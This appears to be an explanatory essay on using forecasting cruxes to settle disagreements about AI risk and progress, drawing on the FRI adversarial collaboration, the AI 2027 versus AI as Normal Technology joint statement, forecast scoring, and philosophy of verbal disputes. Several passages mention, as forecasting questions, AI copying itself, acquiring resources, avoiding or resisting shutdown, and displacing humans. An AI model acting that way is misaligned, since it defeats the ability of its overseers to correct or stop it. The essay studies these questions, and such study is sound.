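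If Ana and Ben keep agreeing about every test, their remaining disagreement may be about words, importance or values. Perhaps Ben reserves the word "reason" for beings with conscious understanding. Perhaps both think that models lack such understanding, but only Ben thinks it matters. Or perhaps Ben wants more evidence than Ana before a model works unsupervised, because he thinks a mistake would be more harmful than she does. More logic problems won't settle that last disagreement, so they should discuss the harm, which may raise factual questions of its own.

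### Finding the observation that would move each side most

When people do disagree about facts, they still have to choose which fact to check. The best choice is an observation that would change their minds about the larger question, often called a crux. To find one, each person can estimate how likely a possible event is and how likely they would think the larger claim is if the event happened. Those two numbers and their current estimate for the claim determine what they should believe if the event doesn't happen, because the current estimate must equal the average of the two later estimates, weighted by the probability of each outcome.

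Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who sees a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Alice also sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, Alice would raise the estimate to 28%. If it doesn't, the estimate should fall to 15.7%, because the average of the two estimates, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must equal the original 20%.

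We can put a number on how informative the question is for Alice. If an estimate moves from p₀ to p, the information gained is

p·ln(p/p₀) + (1−p)·ln((1−p)/(1−p₀))

This comes to 0.0184 if the event happens and 0.0062 if it doesn't, or 0.0104 on average, weighted by Alice's probabilities. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.50 on average, so the question is about 2% as informative as that.

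Even with that low score, Alice's question would have ranked among the better ones in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues. Because the score is an average, it can be low even for an event that would change someone's mind a great deal. For example, participants who were sceptical about AI risk would have raised their median estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, but they put the chance of that at only about 0.2%. Such an event is worth watching for, but it is too unlikely to be a good way to settle a disagreement by a set date.

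### An experiment with 22 forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study, an adversarial collaboration, over eight weeks in April and May 2023. The institute defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an economic or population collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and 2 experts | 11 AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well |
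| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range of estimates after | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the small movement in the concerned group may have had little to do with the discussions. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the policy response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention.

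Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. When the organisers asked each group for the other side's best arguments, the answers closely matched what the other side had written.

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Knowing the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. If the answer were yes, the median sceptic would move from 0.1% to 1%, but the median concerned participant would still be at 25%.

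Some famous indicators were less informative. The median member of each group would not have changed their estimate of the risk after learning whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030. Many participants saw no clear connection between growth and catastrophe, and many thought 4% growth would not be very surprising.

Each group's most informative question was whether people it trusted would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster in 2030 would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a change of mind by trusted people would suggest that surprising new evidence had appeared. That is reasonable, but such questions don't help anyone choose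 a test, because they don't specify what the evidence would be.

Near-term questions had so little effect partly for a mathematical reason. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't also expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, because the average of their possible later estimates would then exceed 0.1%. Many events that nobody asked about could also happen between 2030 and 2100. And the organisers didn't ask what participants would believe if several surprising things happened together, which might have changed their estimates much more.

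Changing the question narrowed the gap much more than discussion did. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40% when asked about a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low well-being. Both groups also thought that AGI₂ would probably exist by 2100, with medians of 90% and 88%. But the groups disagreed widely about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2045 from the concerned group and 2450 from the sceptics.

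Some of that 405-year difference could come from different uses of words. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024), asked whether "displaced" covers a world in which people follow the advice of AIs that truly represent their interests. Greenblatt also found the focus on extinction potentially misleading, because extremely bad outcomes from AI seemed perhaps five times as likely as extinction. But a different definition of catastrophe wouldn't remove the whole disagreement, because the medians were still 1% and 32% when the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of people before 2100.

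The lack of movement isn't unusual. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tournament in which four months of discussion barely moved either side. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated, often because each side had learned when its own theory applied.

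### What two opposing camps agreed on

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* both appeared in April 2025 and quickly came to stand for opposite views. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will transform the world within about a decade, with progress speeding up sharply once AI automates AI research. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts gradual change, as with electricity or the internet. That July, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. They published their joint statement in November.

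| Subject | Agreed | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Most existing ones will probably saturate within a few years | How much a saturated benchmark shows about doing the real job |
| Everyday tasks | AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029 | Whether developers will probably fix such flaws within ten years or take much longer |
| Strong AGI (AGI₃) | It probably won't arrive before 2029, and wouldn't be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade | Whether it is likely by the mid-2030s, and whether developers could build it in a laboratory |
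| Automated AI research | Rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous | Whether automation would lead to superintelligence or run into limits outside the laboratory |
| Safety | Nobody has solved alignment (making AI behave as people intend), and today's AI should not control critical systems | Whether other safeguards would still work on strong AGI |

This is not a compromise between the two views. Two months earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a middle ground is hard to find because the two sides agree about the next few years but disagree enormously about what comes later. Agreement on predictions therefore shows that a dispute is about words, importance or values only if it extends to the period in dispute. Here the predictions match only for the next few years, so the usual near-term tests can't tell the two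 views apart.

The disagreement about benchmarks can be tested sooner, because it concerns construct validity. Both sides expect the same scores, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect a much larger gap between scores and useful work. Comparing benchmark estimates with companies' own records, as Naam does, provides better evidence on that question than another set of high scores.

A procedure that only compares two sides also can't detect a mistake that both of them make. All the signatories expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science". Ten months after the statement, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Nobody reading the statement in 2025 would have expected such a result so soon, though one could defend the prediction by saying that mathematics isn't science, or that the agents weren't independent because people had chosen the problem.

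A reader of the joint statement asked which evidence from the next two or three years would most change each side's view. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this in the statement, where they accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, which therefore bears directly on the dispute.

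In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) regards METR's assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

The second conclusion depends on a loop with three steps: better AI has to supply more research labour, the extra labour has to increase total research effort, and that effort has to produce better AI. A doubling in speed counts against the view that a shortage of computing power would stop extra labour from helping at all, though computing power could still become a bottleneck later. Doubting that AI caused the speed-up doesn't fully answer the argument, because progress must then have come more easily than expected for some other reason, which strengthens the case for the third step.

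The assessment provides less information about the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor stress, such as the need for real-world feedback. To test their view, an evaluator would need to check whether progress slows on tasks that depend on such feedback after speeding up on tasks that don't.

Readers who accepted the same estimate also changed their minds by very different amounts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, changed his views only slightly because he already expected something similar. Greenblatt, by contrast, had expected AI to make research only 1.15 to 1.3 times faster that year. How much readers update depends on how far the evidence is from what they expected, so a small update doesn't mean they thought the evidence was weak.

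### What scoring forecasts adds

Writing down predictions also lets people check them later. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by several groups, including Todd's own.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
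| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI assistance | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
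| AI solves a major open mathematical problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Without written forecasts, people could easily come to believe they had expected all this. The scores show that these forecasters erred in the same direction, and that even Todd, who was more optimistic than most, was too cautious about both benchmarks. Todd's revenue forecast may turn out to be an exception, since its median was $225 billion by the end of 2026.

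But whether "almost everyone" is accurate depends on which forecasts one looks at. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a different survey, in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, and about 13 points too low on a test of simple computer use. They also leaned towards caution, but less than Todd's table suggests.

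The six misses in the table also aren't independent evidence. Models that improve at mathematics tend to improve at programming too, so a forecaster who underestimates one cause of progress will miss several questions together.

Resolving a question settles what the number is, but people usually care about what they took the number to represent. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as on FrontierMath, and having new mathematical insights. A FrontierMath score of 94% couldn't have shown whether that gap existed, but AI's solutions to open problems showed that it was smaller than expected.

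Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or GDP by now. People can still disagree about whether AI is transforming the world, depending on whether they rely on benchmark results or employment figures. Scoring the forecasts can't settle how much weight each measure should get. The benchmark results also aren't evidence for *AI 2027* over *AI as Normal Technology*, because both predicted that benchmarks would saturate.

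Even AI's success in mathematics might have changed few minds about risk. Participants in the 2023 collaboration estimated the chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median estimate was 20% among sceptics and 10% in the concerned group. If it happened, the sceptics' median estimate of catastrophe would be 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the concerned group's would be 20%, slightly lower than if it didn't happen.

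Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 has a different problem, because its question may never get a clear answer. In January, Cotra forecast that METR's time horizon would end the year at 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above 40. If the March revision to more than 100 hours is right, the outcome will be well above that range. A range like this should miss two times in five, so it would take many such forecasts, not one miss, to show poor judgement.

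Cotra suspects that METR will struggle to create tasks long enough to measure the best models through the end of the year. Agents had already completed some very precisely specified projects, such as writing a compiler, that would take a person weeks or months. A forecaster could say that AI had passed 100 hours by March if those projects count, but not if only tasks like METR's do. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would take, which could give another answer. Forecasters who want to score their predictions at the end of the year need to choose one of these definitions at the start.

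A good record on near-term questions does not show how far to trust someone about distant ones. Most of the collaboration's questions will have answers by 2030, and those answers may show that one group understood this decade's AI better. Jhrosenberg and colleagues leave open how much that should affect anyone's view of the risk by 2100.

### Where facts and interpretation overlap

The procedure assumes that people can separate what happened from what it means. Several philosophers have given reasons to doubt that this is fully possible.

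In "The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory" (1906), the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem described a visitor to a laboratory who sees an iron bar swing and a spot of light move along a ruler. The experimenter there reports measuring the electrical resistance of a coil. Making that report requires accepting a good deal of physics. An AI evaluator who reports that a model "repaired the fault" likewise relies on assumptions about what the automated checks detect.

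People's expectations can also affect how they read a forecasting question. Rosenberg and colleagues consider the question "Will an AI resist being shut down?" Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may imagine a system defying powerful governments, while someone who doesn't may imagine an incident that meets the definition only technically. Both might answer "probably" but have quite different events in mind.

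Duhem also argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. A prediction follows from the hypothesis together with assumptions about the equipment and the rest of the theory, so when the prediction fails, the hypothesis or any of the assumptions could be wrong. The philosopher W. V. Quine went further in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), arguing that people can keep any belief, whatever happens, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

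*The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from an adversarial collaboration between supporters of rival theories of consciousness, explains that some theories clearly predict the result of a given experiment, while others need extra assumptions to predict anything. Supporters of a theory that needs extra assumptions have less confidence in its prediction, so a failed prediction counts less against the theory.

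Blaming the test is sometimes right, as it was when Lawsen objected to Apple's unsolvable River Crossing puzzles. The objection should be testable, however. Suppose the model scores 75% on the version with meaningless labels and Carla, who predicted 30%, says that the problems must have leaked into its training data. The evaluator can write new problems and test the model again. If it still scores 75%, Carla can blame something else, but each new explanation implies a prediction that can be checked, and a series of failed explanations is good evidence against her original view. Her objections are easier to judge if the evaluator asks her before the test which faults would invalidate it.

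Quine's essay also challenges the idea of a verbal dispute, because it denies a sharp line between what a word means and what people believe about the thing it names. If Carla responds to the result by saying that "real reasoning" was never about scores, there may be no definite answer to whether she has changed the meaning of the word or a belief about reasoning. But everyone can see that she no longer predicts 30%, which is enough to settle the question the test was meant to answer.

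Words such as "capable" raise another difficulty because they describe and evaluate at once. Hilary Putnam argued in "The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy" (2002) that many words do this. Calling a teacher cruel describes how the teacher behaves and condemns it, and someone who didn't understand the condemnation wouldn't know which other behaviour to call cruel. Similarly, calling an accountant capable describes what the accountant can do and judges it good enough for the job. An evaluator who replaces "capable" with "gets 95% of these tax returns right" still relies on a view about which returns matter and which mistakes are serious.

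Putnam argued against an absolute division between facts and values, but accepted that the distinction is useful in some contexts. Chalmers similarly presents the method for verbal disputes as a heuristic that uses clear cases to help with unclear ones. It doesn't give a strict definition or work mechanically.

The procedure requires only an observation that both sides would report in the same way, even if the observation depends on some theory and the distinction between fact and interpretation isn't sharp. Apple's team and Lawsen disagreed about what the Tower of Hanoi results meant, but neither disputed which moves the rules allow. Similarly, Ana and Carla can agree on whether an answer to a logic problem is correct, even if they have very different ideas about minds. If two people don't agree on any such observation, they can't yet settle their dispute with a test, and should first look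 for one they would both accept.

People can misjudge whether a dispute is verbal or factual. Vermeulen (2018) argues in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness* that accounts like Chalmers's, which focus on the meaning of the disputed sentence, miss some merely verbal disputes. Wrongly calling a factual dispute verbal is usually worse. Cohnitz (2020) explains in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. Wrongly ending a dispute about a dangerous ability could stop people from looking for evidence they need, whereas treating a verbal dispute as factual may only waste a test. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who calls a careful philosophical debate merely verbal. The same rule makes sense for arguments about AI, at least until the two sides have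 tried several tests on which their predictions might differ.
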